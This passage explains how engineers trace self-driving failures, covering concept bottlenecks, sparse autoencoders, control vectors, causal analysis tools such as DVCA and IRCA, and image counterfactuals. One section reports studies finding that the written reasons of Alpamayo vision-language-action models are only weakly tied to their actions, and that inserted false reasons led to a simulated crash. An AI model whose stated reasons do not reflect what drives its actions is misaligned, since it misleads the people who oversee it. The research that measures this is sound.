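If a single concept had exactly these three values in 1,000 scenes, it would be present in about 164 of them.

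| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier says yes | 126 | 422 |
| Classifier says no | 38 | 414 |

A classifier that always predicted that the concept was absent would be right in 836 scenes, compared with 540 for this one, but it would be useless because it would never find the concept. A positive prediction from the imagined classifier raises the chance that the concept is present only from 16% to 23%, while a negative one lowers it to 8%. A low score, like the one for the cyclist, would therefore be better evidence about the road than a high one. But these figures are averages over many concepts, and the results for a particular concept may be much better or worse. Kenny and colleagues also used different lists of concepts for different datasets, so the averages need not apply to the list on the test car.

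False positives make it harder to trace a failure to its cause. At the cone, the display showed a stopped vehicle that did not exist. If the classifier often makes this mistake, most of these false positives must be harmless, or the car would stop constantly. An engineer who finds a high score just before a failure then needs evidence that this one mattered when so many others did not. Changing the score and recomputing the rewards provides that evidence.

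Some of the errors could be in the labels. Nobody could label 130 million scenes by hand, so a program presumably labeled them by applying rules to the recorded positions and speeds. For instance, a rule might count a vehicle as stopped below a certain speed, and a classifier that disagreed with the rule near that speed would not necessarily be wrong.

Accurate concepts can still be too broad. "Approaching stopped vehicle" combines three facts: a vehicle is ahead, it has stopped, and the car is getting closer to it. The score is low if the car fails to detect the vehicle or if it detects the vehicle but classifies it as moving, and in both cases raising the score makes the car stop. The same problem arises when correcting u in the car with two numbers. To tell these failures apart, engineers would need separate concepts for the vehicle's presence and its motion. For traffic lights, they would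 need separate concepts for at least the light's presence, its colour and the lane it governs.

### Concepts missing from the list

A bottleneck can also remove information. Suppose the planner's features contain a red light, but the list has no concept for it and no other concept's score reflects it. The reward layer can't take the light into account, and the car drives on. As with CIM, which had no input for traffic lights, overwriting changes nothing, so an engineer would mistake the failure for a misused reading. Retraining the reward layer could not help without information about the light.

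Engineers can detect this by training a separate classifier to find the red light in the features before the bottleneck. If the classifier succeeds, the problem is the list of concepts. If it fails, the information was probably lost earlier or never entered the planner, as with the cyclist.

A longer list of concepts would help, and MIT News mentions this as a possible next step. But each new concept needs labels, and those labels may not transfer to other conditions. Keser (2023) found in *Interpretable Model Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* that concept-bottleneck models coped poorly with a change of domain, so engineers can't simply reuse expensive labels in a similar setting. Keser's remedy is a filter that makes the network less sensitive to colour. This also removes bias from skin colour when the network recognises people, but it could remove the difference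 between red and green traffic lights.

### Did people predict the car better?

Kenny and colleagues set out to help people form better expectations of what a car will do, so their main evidence comes from drivers and volunteers. The preprint reports a study with 120 participants. According to The Rundown, the *Nature* version includes an online study with nine Motional experts and 30 people without expertise, and a separate study of situational awareness that analysed 99 participants after attention checks. In the situational awareness study, some people were shown the concepts and others were shown information about speed and steering.

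People given the concepts predicted the car's behaviour better, including in surprising events. The comparison with speed and steering makes it less likely that just any extra information would have helped as much. The recordings came from public roads around Las Vegas, but a person was driving, so the planner's mistakes had no effect on what happened next.

Drivers can also predict the car's behavior better without knowing its correct cause. If the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" also rises at red lights, a driver who sees a high score still knows that the car is about to stop, but an engineer who used the score to find out why could be misled. None of the studies established that CW-Net reduces crashes, and the researchers' project page describes it as a proof of concept, tested in a few scenarios with one type of planner.

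According to the project page, drivers also needed time to interpret the probabilities, and a commercial display must not distract them. *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, 2024) found that people felt less safe and more anxious when a car's explanations revealed more perception errors. A safety driver may be right to worry, as one was after seeing the low score for the cyclist. But for a passenger who can't take over, it may be better to record the concepts for engineers and leave them off the screen.

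## Sparse features and stated reasons in large driving models

Large driving models usually have no layer of named concepts like the one in CW-Net. Most are transformers, which split their input into pieces called tokens, such as a patch of an image or one past position of a car. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token, and successive layers pass information between the tokens. Information about a red light can therefore end up in many hidden states.

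A transformer may also represent more features than a hidden state has coordinates, which researchers call superposition. It can give each feature a direction, meaning a fixed combination of coordinates, and the features interfere little as long as few are present at the same time. Such a model can't be disentangled in the strict sense, because that would require a separate coordinate for each feature. Engineers instead have to find the direction that encodes the light's colour and check whether the driving depends on it.

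A vision-language-action model is a single network that takes images and text and outputs actions. Several such models also provide evidence by generating a written reason before outputting an action.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's hidden states without changing the network. For a hidden state h, it computes a weighted sum w·h + b and predicts, for example, "red" if the result is positive. If the probe works on new examples, the hidden state contains the information in an easily readable form. In the car with two numbers, a probe would find red lights equally well whether the car stored p and s or u and v, because s = (u − v)/√2 is a weighted sum of u and v. But the probe would also work on the car with the threshold set too high, which still drives on at red lights, so a probe can't show that the car uses the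 information it stores.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without labels. It turns a hidden state h into a list of feature activations z and then rebuilds the hidden state from them:

z = ReLU(W₁(h − b₂) + b₁) and ĥ = W₂z + b₂,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

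‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt hidden state, and the second penalises using many features at once. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest activations.

Suppose an SAE with two features, each with a direction of length 1, learns from the car that stores u and v. One solution has the features "light present" and "light red". A red light activates both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2. Another solution has the features "light that isn't red", with direction (0.71, 0.71), and "red light", with direction (1, 0). A red light then activates only the second feature, at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41. Both solutions rebuild every scene perfectly and have a penalty of 1 for a light that isn't red, so training favours the second solution because its penalty for red lights is lower.

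The SAE would learn the same two features from the car that stores p and s, since rotating or reflecting the hidden states changes neither term of the objective. Those features are "red light" and "light that isn't red", rather than presence and colour. When the car misreads a signal, "light that isn't red" is active, and when it misses one, neither feature is, so an engineer can tell the two failures apart by reading the activations. Overwriting "red light" alone still doesn't distinguish them, because setting it to 1.41 makes the car brake in both cases.

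SAEs and disentangled representations are both meant to separate the properties of a scene. Most of the VAE methods assume that the factors are independent, whereas an SAE assumes that few features are active at a time. The theorem on unlabelled data does not rule out recovering the factors when this sparsity assumption holds. The assumption suits traffic lights, which are absent from most frames, better than speed, which has a value in every frame.

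### Changing a forecast

*Words in Motion* (Taş and Wagner, 2024) applied both tools to three transformers that forecast where other road users will go. Each transformer receives a road user's past motion, a map and traffic light states, and returns six possible future paths. Each hidden state is a vector of 128 numbers.

The researchers sorted recorded motion by direction (left, right, straight or stationary), speed (high, moderate, low or backwards), acceleration and type of road user. They detected all four in the hidden states using linear probes. In one of the transformers, RedMotion, the speed probe was 94.5% accurate on Waymo's recordings and 75.3% accurate on another dataset, Argoverse 2. Finding speed in the hidden states is to be expected, because the models receive past speeds as input.

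To test whether the forecasts depend on these features, Taş and Wagner built control vectors, which are directions that someone can add to a hidden state to change the output:

1. They collected hidden states from examples with opposite features, such as low and high speed.
2. They subtracted the low-speed hidden states from the high-speed ones.
3. They used principal component analysis to find the single direction that best summarises these differences.
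4. While the model made a forecast, they multiplied this direction by a number τ and added it to the hidden states of the past motion.

A second version converted the hidden states into SAE features before subtracting, then converted the result back. Setting τ = −50 reduced the forecast speed by about 50%, and other values had nearly proportional effects. A straight line explained 98.4% of the variation in the effect, compared with 96.9% without the SAE, so most of the control was available without it.

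Taş and Wagner also altered the recordings so that road users moved at about half their real speed in the part RedMotion had to predict. The best of RedMotion's six forecasts was then wrong by 3.27 metres on average. Adding the speed vector with τ = −50 reduced this error to 1.17 metres and the share of forecasts that missed the true path from 58% to 24%. Because the researchers created the change in speed and knew its size, the test is better evidence that the vector controls speed than that it would help with an unfamiliar city.

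The angles between the vectors are a problem for attribution. Two directions with nothing in common are 90 degrees apart, but the vectors for speed, acceleration and road-user type (from pedestrian to vehicle) were only 7 to 12 degrees apart, or 7 to 10 with the SAE. Taş and Wagner say this is because all three vectors lead to faster motion. Because the vectors are so close, adding the speed vector also moves the hidden state towards "vehicle". Uber's software both mislabelled Elaine Herzberg and misjudged her speed. If a forecasting transformer made the same mistakes and a control vector corrected its forecast, an engineer could not tell which error had mattered.

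The same entanglement appeared in one of the forecasts. When the researchers increased the speed of a car that was about to turn right, its forecast route also changed to fit the lanes. A faster car might well take another route, so the new forecast could be sensible, but the change in route makes the result harder to attribute to speed alone.

### Features inside two planners

Forecasting models receive the state of a traffic light as data, so they can't show how a planner infers that state from an image. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, trained SAEs on a planner that uses one front camera, the car's past motion and a navigation command. The planner combines these inputs into a single hidden state of 384 numbers, from which it proposes 50 paths and chooses one.

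Features that tended to be active together formed four groups, which identified the navigation command with 98.3% accuracy. Because the planner had received the command as input, this result mainly shows that the SAE preserves information, and says less about driving. When the researchers combined images with different commands and past motions, the image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features. Interactions between the image and the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%, and the remaining two thirds came from the command and the past motion.

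They then used an image-editing model to turn green lights red, keeping the command and past motion the same. In the published example, a few features changed sharply and the planner's output switched from driving on to stopping. Other edits added stop signs or pedestrians. If the features that respond to these edits make the car stop, raising them directly should also cause braking.

The evidence for this is weak. The effect on braking had the expected sign in 61% of cases, compared with about half expected by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. Gagvani and colleagues call the relation consistently positive but acknowledge that some features respond to the image without a clear effect on braking. Several features may have to change together to stop the car, in which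 case testing them one by one would underestimate their role. The edits also changed only the colour of existing lights. The researchers would need to remove the lights as well to distinguish missed signals from misread ones.

Adding a small network that used the SAE's features to correct the planner's choice of path reduced the average error by 3.44%. But a version that used the original hidden state instead achieved 80% of that improvement.

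Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, found stronger evidence that individual features affect driving. They studied GTRS, a planner that gives each possible path separate scores for collisions, progress, obeying traffic lights and other criteria. They placed an SAE with 256 features just before these scores so they could measure how each feature affects each score.

Several features responded to a car ahead, and they influenced every score, including the one for traffic lights. A car close in front often means there is a junction, so GTRS had probably learned to use the car as a clue to the light. This is the causal confusion that de Haan and colleagues described, but here the researchers could locate it in particular features. Another weakness is that the traffic-light score is highest when there is no light at all, so a planner that missed a red light could give the top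 score to driving on, just as it would on an open road.

Motzkus and Bernhard also distinguish how active a feature is from how much it contributes to the chosen path. In one scene, a feature for yellow markings at left turns was strongly active but counted against the chosen path, which went straight on. This distinction could help find misused readings. If the car drove on while a "red light" feature was active but hardly affected any score, the planner had the information and failed to use it.

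Motzkus and Bernhard then switched off three features. The overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, and the score for staying on the drivable area rose from 0.746 to 0.875. The progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538. The features clearly affect what the planner does, but they chose them for their large influence on the scores and not for a known meaning, so the improvement doesn't explain what had been wrong. The car also became more cautious, which may account for much of the gain. Switching off three random features would be a useful comparison.

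### How stable the features are

Adding an SAE to a planner changes the planner, because the SAE never rebuilds the hidden states perfectly. The original GTRS had a driving score of 0.524. With the chosen SAE, which preserved 99.5% of the variance in the hidden states, the score fell to 0.496 before the researchers switched off any features. Other SAEs of the same general type gave scores from 0.418 to 0.552, and this spread is larger than the gain from switching off the three features. A cause of failure that engineers find in the modified planner may therefore not be the cause in the original planner that drove the car.

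The features an SAE learns also depend on how many it has. Motzkus and Bernhard measured how closely the best single feature matched each part of the car's own state, such as its speed. The average correlation was 0.85 with 256 features but at most 0.80 with 1,024, apparently because the larger SAEs spread the same information over several features. Overwriting the "speed" feature in a larger SAE would then correct only part of the information about speed.

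Archetypal SAEs, a variant meant to give more stable features, require each feature's direction to be a weighted average of real hidden states. In GTRS, they reduced the driving score to 0.151, so their features are a poor guide to how the planner normally works.

The random seed may also cause instability, as it did for the VAEs that Locatello and colleagues compared. Before relying on a "red light" feature, engineers should retrain the SAE with a new seed and check that a matching feature appears and has the same effect on braking. Gagvani and colleagues grouped features using two methods, which agreed on 94.3% of the features, but both methods started from the same SAE.

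### How Alpamayo learns to give reasons

Written reasons seem to avoid the problem of naming features, because the model generates the words. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is a well-known example. The model receives images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, writes a reason, and then produces a path for the next six seconds. A typical reason is that the car should slow down for speed bumps ahead.

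NVIDIA calls the reasons in its training data a "chain of causation" because each one links something visible in the scene to a specific driving decision. It criticises earlier datasets for giving vague advice to be careful and for citing irrelevant causes such as sunny weather. Some of the reasons in those datasets referred to events that had not happened yet, because the labellers had seen the whole video. NVIDIA combines automatic labelling with human work to produce its own reasons.

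*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains how the model learns from them. For the text, training minimises the cross-entropy,

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the input and yₜ is the next piece of the reference text. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.9, the cost is 0.11, and if it gives it 0.1, the cost is 2.3. A separate part of the model, the action expert, learns to produce the path. Training mixes the recorded action a with random noise ε,

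zₜ = (1 − t)ε + ta,

and teaches the action expert to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the action. On the road, the action expert starts with noise and follows its own predictions until it reaches a path.

NVIDIA adds a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for good reasons, as graded by another large model, and for consistency between its reasons and actions. By NVIDIA's own measurements, this improved the quality of the reasons by 45% and their consistency with the actions by 37%.

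None of this guarantees that the written reason is the real one. The cross-entropy compares the text with a reference explanation of what a driver did, but the network may have acted for a different reason. It also treats all words alike, so it penalises writing "green" instead of "red" no more than an equally improbable but harmless mistake. The action expert can use the image tokens as well as the text, so, unlike in CW-Net's main version, the colour of a light can affect the path without passing through the part that people read. Rewarding agreement between the reason and the action doesn't guarantee that the reason is real either, since the two may agree only because both depend on the same images.

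### Replacing the reason

Two studies in 2026 tested this directly by changing the text and leaving the images alone. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) first compared the stated reasons with the scene and the action in the CARLA simulator. It tested Alpamayo-R1, its successor Alpamayo 1.5, and ORION, which was trained on data from CARLA. The table gives the results within ten metres of a red light.

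| Model | Mentions a light | Colour is right, if mentioned | Action fits the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 85.5% | 54.0% | 77% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 74.8% | 72.1% | 87% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 88.5% | 87.3% | 96% |

A model may detect something without mentioning it, so the shortfalls in the three columns can't be read directly as the rates of missed signals, misread signals and misused readings. The Alpamayo models mentioned a car stopped in the next lane about 99% of the time from far away but only 57% and 72% of the time at medium range, apparently because it no longer mattered. The test in the last column is also lenient, because the categories overlap. At speeds of two to four metres per second, both Alpamayo models planned to hold their speed practically every time, whether the written decision was to accelerate or to slow down, and some of these cases still counted as a fit.

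The researchers then replaced the stated reasons with other text. For ORION, text that had accompanied braking shortened the planned path by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the words made almost no difference (0.43 metres), and repeating the word "depicts" shortened the path by 0.85 metres. ORION's text therefore affects its driving, but the text's meaning doesn't seem to matter. Across all the scenarios, ORION's actions generally matched its text best, so agreement between text and action was misleading.

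Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the inserted reasons. On an empty road, a reason about a stopped car that wasn't there shortened the path over two seconds by 0.39 metres, while a reason to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When Nguyen and colleagues kept inserting the false reason, the car fell 20 metres behind within six seconds. False text could also cause crashes. When a real pedestrian was near the kerb, the car always stopped with its own reasons, but it hit the pedestrian in all four trials with an inserted message that the road was clear. The same message had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane.

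These effects are probably larger than they would be on a real road. The Alpamayo models learned from real images, so they may process simulated ones poorly and depend more on the text. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, avoided this problem by using 349 real driving events in the format the models were built for. They compared each change with a harmless rewording of the same reason to exclude sensitivity to phrasing. The first four rows show the average shift in the path beyond the shift from rewording.

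| Change | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason deleted | 0.22 m | 0.005 m |
| Decision taken from another scene | 0.07 m | 0.48 m |
| Decision negated | 0.10 m | 0.60 m |
| Decision rewritten to be wrong | 0.48 m | 0.64 m |
| Cameras blanked | 3.24 m | 3.28 m |

Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasons and actions are only weakly connected, because even the largest effect was less than a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a demanding comparison, since a car without images lacks nearly everything it needs. Giving Alpamayo 1.5 the wrong decision moved the end of its path about two metres more than rewording the reason did, which could matter at a stop line. Deleting the reason had no more effect than rewording it, so the model can evidently plan from the images without the text, though false text can change the plan.

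Both studies found that Alpamayo 1.5 responds to the meaning of its reasons more consistently than Alpamayo-R1. Nguyen and colleagues credit reinforcement learning for the difference. Manalu and colleagues report that the tested version of R1 had not received this training, so the gains NVIDIA reported from it don't apply to that version. But Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, according to Nguyen and colleagues, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause.

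Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models' paths match their unedited text. When Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would move left or right, its path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 cases. For another model, AutoVLA, the figure was 187 of 202 on a different dataset. Alpamayo's figure may be too low, because the researchers checked only where the path ended. On a road that bends to the right, a car that nudges left around a lorry will still end up on the right.

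Suppose Alpamayo 1.5 drives through a red light after writing that the light is green. An engineer could replace that sentence with "stop for the red light" and have the model plan again from the same images. If it still drives on, the original sentence probably didn't cause the failure. If it stops, the original sentence may still not have been the cause, because an instruction to stop might stop the car whatever had gone wrong. The model also slowed down for a stopped car that wasn't there.

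Deleting the sentence would be more informative because it adds no new instruction. If the car then stops, the images were enough for the right decision, and the false sentence had prevented it. If the car drives on, there is also a fault outside the sentence. The action expert may have failed to detect the light in the images or got its colour wrong, or it may have represented the colour correctly but not used it.

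## Finding the cause by changing one thing and rerunning

An engineer can delete a sentence and have the model plan again without interpreting the network's hidden states. In the same way, they can change one component's output, one input or one object in the scene, repeat the failed drive and see whether the failure disappears. Removing the cone in front of the MIT and Motional car was a manual test of this kind. In a simulator, software can try the possible changes automatically.

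### But-for causes and actual causes

A fault is a but-for cause of a failure if the failure would not have happened without it. When two faults are present and each is enough to cause the failure on its own, neither meets this definition. The car with two numbers is an example if it misreads a red light and its braking threshold is also too high. Correcting only the reading doesn't make it brake. Correcting only the threshold doesn't either, because the sum is still 1 and the car needs 1.5. The car brakes only when both are corrected.

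The opposite problem arises when two faults cause a failure only in combination. Repairing either one prevents the failure, so both are but-for causes, but an engineer who stops after the first successful repair will report only one. According to Waymo, its new predictions and its old rule about clearing the way were such a pair.

Theories of actual causation try to say what caused one particular event even when causes overlap. In Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's well-known definition, roughly speaking, a fault is an actual cause if the failure depends on it after some permitted change to the other conditions. Once the engineer has corrected the threshold, the failure depends on the reading, so the misreading is an actual cause. The same argument applies to the threshold. (A later version of the definition treats the two faults together as the cause and each as a part of it.)

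Hana Chockler and Halpern added a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the failure depends on the fault. Each of the two faults here has a responsibility of ½, while a but-for cause has a responsibility of 1.

Finding such causes can take many reruns. With 20 suspected faults, there are 20 single corrections to try, 190 pairs, and more than a million combinations in all. In 2026, a group at King's College London led by Khen Elimelech announced a faster way to search for the causes of driving failures. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Why do self-driving cars crash?*, the method uses responsibility to decide which candidate causes to examine first, and needs orders of magnitude less computation than a baseline. The group had already built a tool that finds rare scenarios leading to a crash, and the new method explains those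 crashes.

The Brighter Side of News defines actual causality only informally, as looking back after a failure and asking which events caused it. Possible causes include an object the car detected miles before the crash. The article reports no accuracy figures, and it doesn't say whether the group uses Halpern and Pearl's definition or how it measures responsibility.

### Replacing components with ideal ones

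In *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024), Wan, Huai and colleagues automated the but-for test for a whole driving system. Their tool, DVCA, works on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, connected to the LGSVL simulator. Apollo's perception, prediction, planning, control and localization modules send one another messages at least ten times a second.

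DVCA replaces a component's messages with ideal ones, because deleting the messages would break the components that rely on them. The simulator has every road user's position and future path, as well as the car's position, so it can supply perfect perception, prediction and localization. For perfect control, it moves the car exactly along the planned path.

Nobody has a perfect planner, so the search starts by ruling planning in or out:

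1. DVCA makes all the other components ideal and reruns the scenario. If the violation still happens, planning is the cause.
2. Otherwise it makes perception, prediction, control and localization ideal one at a time, in that order. The first replacement that prevents the violation identifies the faulty component.
3. If planning is the cause, DVCA reports the first planned path that breaks a driving rule. For any other component, it looks for the last message at which a switch to ideal output would still have prevented the violation.

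In the second step, DVCA needs to test perception before prediction. Otherwise, it could attribute perception's errors to prediction, because ideal predictions would give the planner the right paths for other road users even if perception was wrong.

The last step uses binary search. A component sends 600 to 1,200 messages in a typical test, so halving the range with each rerun takes about ten reruns. The search finds the point of no return, which may come long after the first error. Suppose a car drives at 14 metres per second, can brake at 7 metres per second squared, and fails to detect a pedestrian for the five seconds before impact. It needs 14 metres to stop, a distance it covers in one second at that speed, so DVCA would report a message from about one second before impact, although the perception error began four seconds earlier.

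Two runs of the same scenario are never quite identical, so the tool replaces messages sent when the car had nearly the same position, speed and acceleration in each. Wan and colleagues suggest repeating each test to reduce the effect of chance. For example, if an unchanged scenario fails in 70% of runs, a single successful rerun after a change is weak evidence that the change prevented the failure, because a success would happen 30% of the time anyway. Five successes in a row would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

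DVCA identified the right component and message for all eight real bugs in the test. But seven of the bugs were in planning, so always choosing planning would have given the right component seven times. The researchers also injected faults into all five components. DVCA again identified the right component every time, and the right message in all but one case, a control fault for which it was off by less than a second.

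Finding the cause took two to four minutes for each of the seven planning bugs and 17 minutes for the perception bug. An experienced researcher often needs half a day or more to understand one recorded drive. In one case, the researchers also compared the lines of code that ran in a failed planning step with those that ran in a successful one. This narrowed about 400,000 lines to 53, including the check that had made the car stop for two obstacles outside its lane.

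### The assumption of a single fault

DVCA assumes that only one component is at fault. Wan and colleagues defend this assumption by citing up to 18,000 miles between disengagements, when a self-driving car hands over control or a person takes over. If one fault has a 1 in 18,000 chance of occurring per mile, two independent faults would cause the same violation about once in 324 million miles.

But faults are often not independent. Sun glare could make perception misread a traffic light and also make localization drift. Cars have backups, so a single fault may do no harm, and a large share of failures could require two faults.

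If the car misreads the light and also has the wrong threshold, it still runs the light when every component except planning is ideal, so DVCA would report planning as the cause and omit the misreading. In Waymo's school bus case, ideal predictions would have prevented the violation. DVCA would therefore have ruled out planning and reported prediction as the cause, whereas Waymo repaired the rule.

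### Several faults inside perception

Three of these difficulties (overlapping faults, errors that spread, and replacements that hide them) are worse within perception, where several sensors feed into one list of objects. *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) addresses them there with a method called IRCA. The paper, presented at the computer security conference NDSS, tests IRCA mainly on Autoware, another open-source driving system.

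IRCA starts with a directed graph of the perception modules, with an arrow from each module to the ones it feeds. It compares each module's output with the true scene and records four kinds of error as 0 or 1: a missing object, a ghost object, a wrong class, and a wrong position, speed or size. The first three correspond to missed, phantom and misread signals. A module's error may come entirely from wrong input, so the method then replaces outputs with correct ones and reruns the scenario to find where the errors began.

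One real failure shows why single corrections are not enough. Autoware did not recognise traffic cones on the road, although it had three ways of detecting them. Each way had two faults:

| Branch | First fault | Second fault |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar network | sometimes misses cones | a validation step discards the cones it finds |
| Lidar clustering | can't group the few points from a cone | a later step gives its objects low priority |
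| Camera | detector misses cones | fusion rejects objects without lidar points |

Correcting only one of these six faults leaves the cone undetected. Of the 15 possible pairs, only the three in the table's rows lead to detection when both faults are corrected. So no fault is a but-for cause, but each of the six is an actual cause with a responsibility of ½.

Wang and colleagues write that they found no faults that had to combine to cause a failure. That is true only within a branch, where either fault is enough to make that branch miss the cone. The overall failure required a fault in every branch, because any working branch would have detected the cone.

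Where branches merge, IRCA gives the merging module the correct output of one branch. If the merged result becomes correct, IRCA searches that branch and ignores the others. If the result stays wrong, the merging module is suspect, since it had a correct input and didn't use it.

The second stage works through a single chain of modules. Suppose modules A, B, C and D pass results along in that order, and A and D are faulty. Replacing D's output always corrects the final result, so doing that alone doesn't show whether D is faulty. IRCA first corrects A and B. The final result is still wrong, so C or D must be faulty. IRCA then corrects C as well, and the result is still wrong, which proves that D fails even on good input. To test A and B, IRCA checks B's output instead of the final result, where D's fault would hide any improvement. Correcting A makes B's output correct, so A is faulty and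 B only passed the error on.

The table shows the share of faulty modules each tool found and how long it took. For the real faults, Wang and colleagues counted the modules in the branch that best matched the tool's answer.

| Test | IRCA | DVCA |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults | 95% | 56% |
| One injected fault | 98% | 91% |
| Two injected faults | 90% | 43% |
| Minutes per real failure | 4.7 | 3.6 |

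DVCA stops after finding one fault, so with two faults it could hardly find more than half. It was also designed to choose between the main components of a car, and this comparison used it for a different task.

Counting only the best-matching branch is enough for an engineer who just wants the car to detect the cone. The other branches also matter for a safety argument, because if engineers repair only the lidar branch, the car detects the cone but still has no working backup. When IRCA had to find the faults in every branch of the camera and lidar system, its F1 score fell from 97% to 78%.

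All the real Autoware faults in these tests were missing objects. The evidence that IRCA can recognise other kinds of error therefore comes mostly from injected faults, though it also traced a real misclassified car and a real ghost object in Apollo. The study left out Autoware's separate traffic-light module.

Wang and colleagues also drove a real car in a small community and analysed two failures. In the first, the test car missed a pedestrian 13 metres ahead, next to a stationary car. Correcting the lidar clustering was enough to make the test car detect the pedestrian. In the second, it missed a traffic cone 10 metres ahead. Correcting both the lidar network and the validation step made it detect the cone, but it labelled the cone "unknown".

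Ruling out a component can also be useful. In simulation, a car stopped in front of an uphill ramp as though it were an obstacle. IRCA found no cause in object recognition, and the researchers discovered that the planner was also receiving unfiltered lidar points. Motional's experimental planner had the opposite fault, as it did not receive perception's detections of cyclists.

### Editing the inputs of an end-to-end model

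An end-to-end model has fewer places to make a replacement. In *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) built one called DriveInsight and edited its inputs instead. DriveInsight combines camera and lidar data into a map of features seen from above. Its planning decoder also receives structured inputs directly from the CARLA simulator, such as the car's speed, its route, nearby obstacles and the state of traffic lights.

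The researchers set each input to zero and measured the driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for violations. The model had already learned to handle missing inputs because some were hidden at random during training.

| Input set to zero | Driving score |
|---|---|
| None | 95.3 |
| Stop signs | 94.9 |
| Obstacles | 94.9 |
| Current speed | 88.6 |
| Camera and lidar features | 51.7 |
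| Traffic lights | 49.7 |
| Target point | 32.6 |
| Route | 20.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that inputs such as the obstacle list are insignificant. But the camera and lidar features also contain information about obstacles, so either source may be enough on its own, and removing just one would then show little. Removing both would be a better test. Their edits to the route and the target point (a distant point the car has to reach) show the same effect. Changing either barely altered where the car went, but changing both redirected it, even towards the edge of the road.

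When the researchers changed the traffic-light input from green to red, the car braked before the stop line. This shows that the planner used the input, but it doesn't test perception, because the simulator supplied the light's state. If the car ran a red light despite receiving the correct state, the fault would have to lie in how the planner used it. The researchers produced some failures of this kind by hiding parts of the camera and lidar features. The car then ran red lights more often, even when it received the relevant structured information.

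The low score without traffic-light input also suggests that the model had learned little about the lights from its cameras. Training did little to encourage this, because it usually supplied the state of the lights as a separate input. A model that has to determine their state from images might therefore fail in quite different ways.

### Editing a photograph

When the network's only input is an image, the light's colour isn't a separate value that an engineer can change, so the engineer has to edit the image. An image counterfactual is an edited image that differs from the original in a specific way and leads the network to a different decision. Changing pixels directly may produce an image unlike anything on the road, so researchers use a generator, a network that makes realistic images from a list of numbers.

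*Understanding Decision-Making of Autonomous Driving via Semantic Attribution* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a generator called BlobGAN, which represents a street scene as up to 40 types of blob. Each blob is an ellipse with a position, size, shape and angle, plus numbers that describe its appearance. Removing a blob removes the corresponding object from the picture. Changing the appearance numbers for a traffic light can turn it from green to red.

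This is a disentangled representation in the tool, not in the driving network. If the light has its own blob, its presence and colour can be changed separately, just as p and s can in the car with two numbers. The driving network receives only the edited image, so it can store presence and colour in any form.

The generator learned from 100,000 unlabelled driving images, so it has the difficulty that Locatello and colleagues identified. Its design encourages each blob to correspond to exactly one object but doesn't guarantee it. Shi and colleagues had to name the blobs afterwards by comparing the pixels each one changed with labelled images, and they added directions such as "left" by hand.

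An engineer can look at the edited image and see whether anything besides the light has changed, but can't do this with a coordinate inside the driving network. The engineer also needs to rebuild the original image from its blobs before changing anything. If the network no longer makes its mistake on the rebuilt image, the generator has already removed the cause, perhaps by making a dim light clearer.

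### Sharing responsibility among blobs

A scene may contain several objects that affect the decision. Shi and colleagues divide the decision among them using Aumann–Shapley values, which come from game theory. Let x be the numbers describing the scene, x̄ a baseline with the information missing, and f the network's score for a decision such as "brake". On a straight path from x̄ to x, the share of number i is

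φᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x̄ + t(x − x̄)) dt.

The formula adds up how much each number changes the score as the input moves gradually from the baseline to the scene. These shares sum to f(x) − f(x̄).

For the two faults that were each enough on their own, let a be 1 if the misreading is present and 0 if it is not, and define b the same way for the wrong threshold. Then f = a + b − ab is 1 if at least one fault is present and 0 otherwise. The derivative of f with respect to a is 1 − b. On the straight path b equals t, so a's share is the integral of 1 − t from 0 to 1, which is ½. By symmetry, b's share is also ½. The method therefore assigns responsibility to both faults, although the but-for test identified neither as a cause.

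But faults that cause a failure only together get the same shares. Here f = ab, the derivative with respect to a is b, and its integral is again ½. An engineer who sees two shares of ½ can't tell whether one repair is enough or both are needed. Chockler and Halpern's measure distinguishes the two cases, because it gives each fault a responsibility of 1 when repairing either one would prevent the failure.

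The shares also depend on the path. If a changes completely before b, a gets the whole share in the first case and none in the second. Mathematically, only the total is independent of the path, though Shi and colleagues write that ideally the choice of path should not affect the results. They replace the straight path with one that first changes the numbers that affect the score least. This produces cleaner maps of the important regions but changes how responsibility is divided.

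The researchers applied the method to a network that predicts from a single image which of four actions are possible: going forward, braking, turning left or turning right. In one scene, the shares suggested that the network had chosen "forward" partly because of a green reflection on a building. To test whether it relied on colour and shape, the researchers added red circles to the images, which made 27.6% of the decisions across the validation set wrong.

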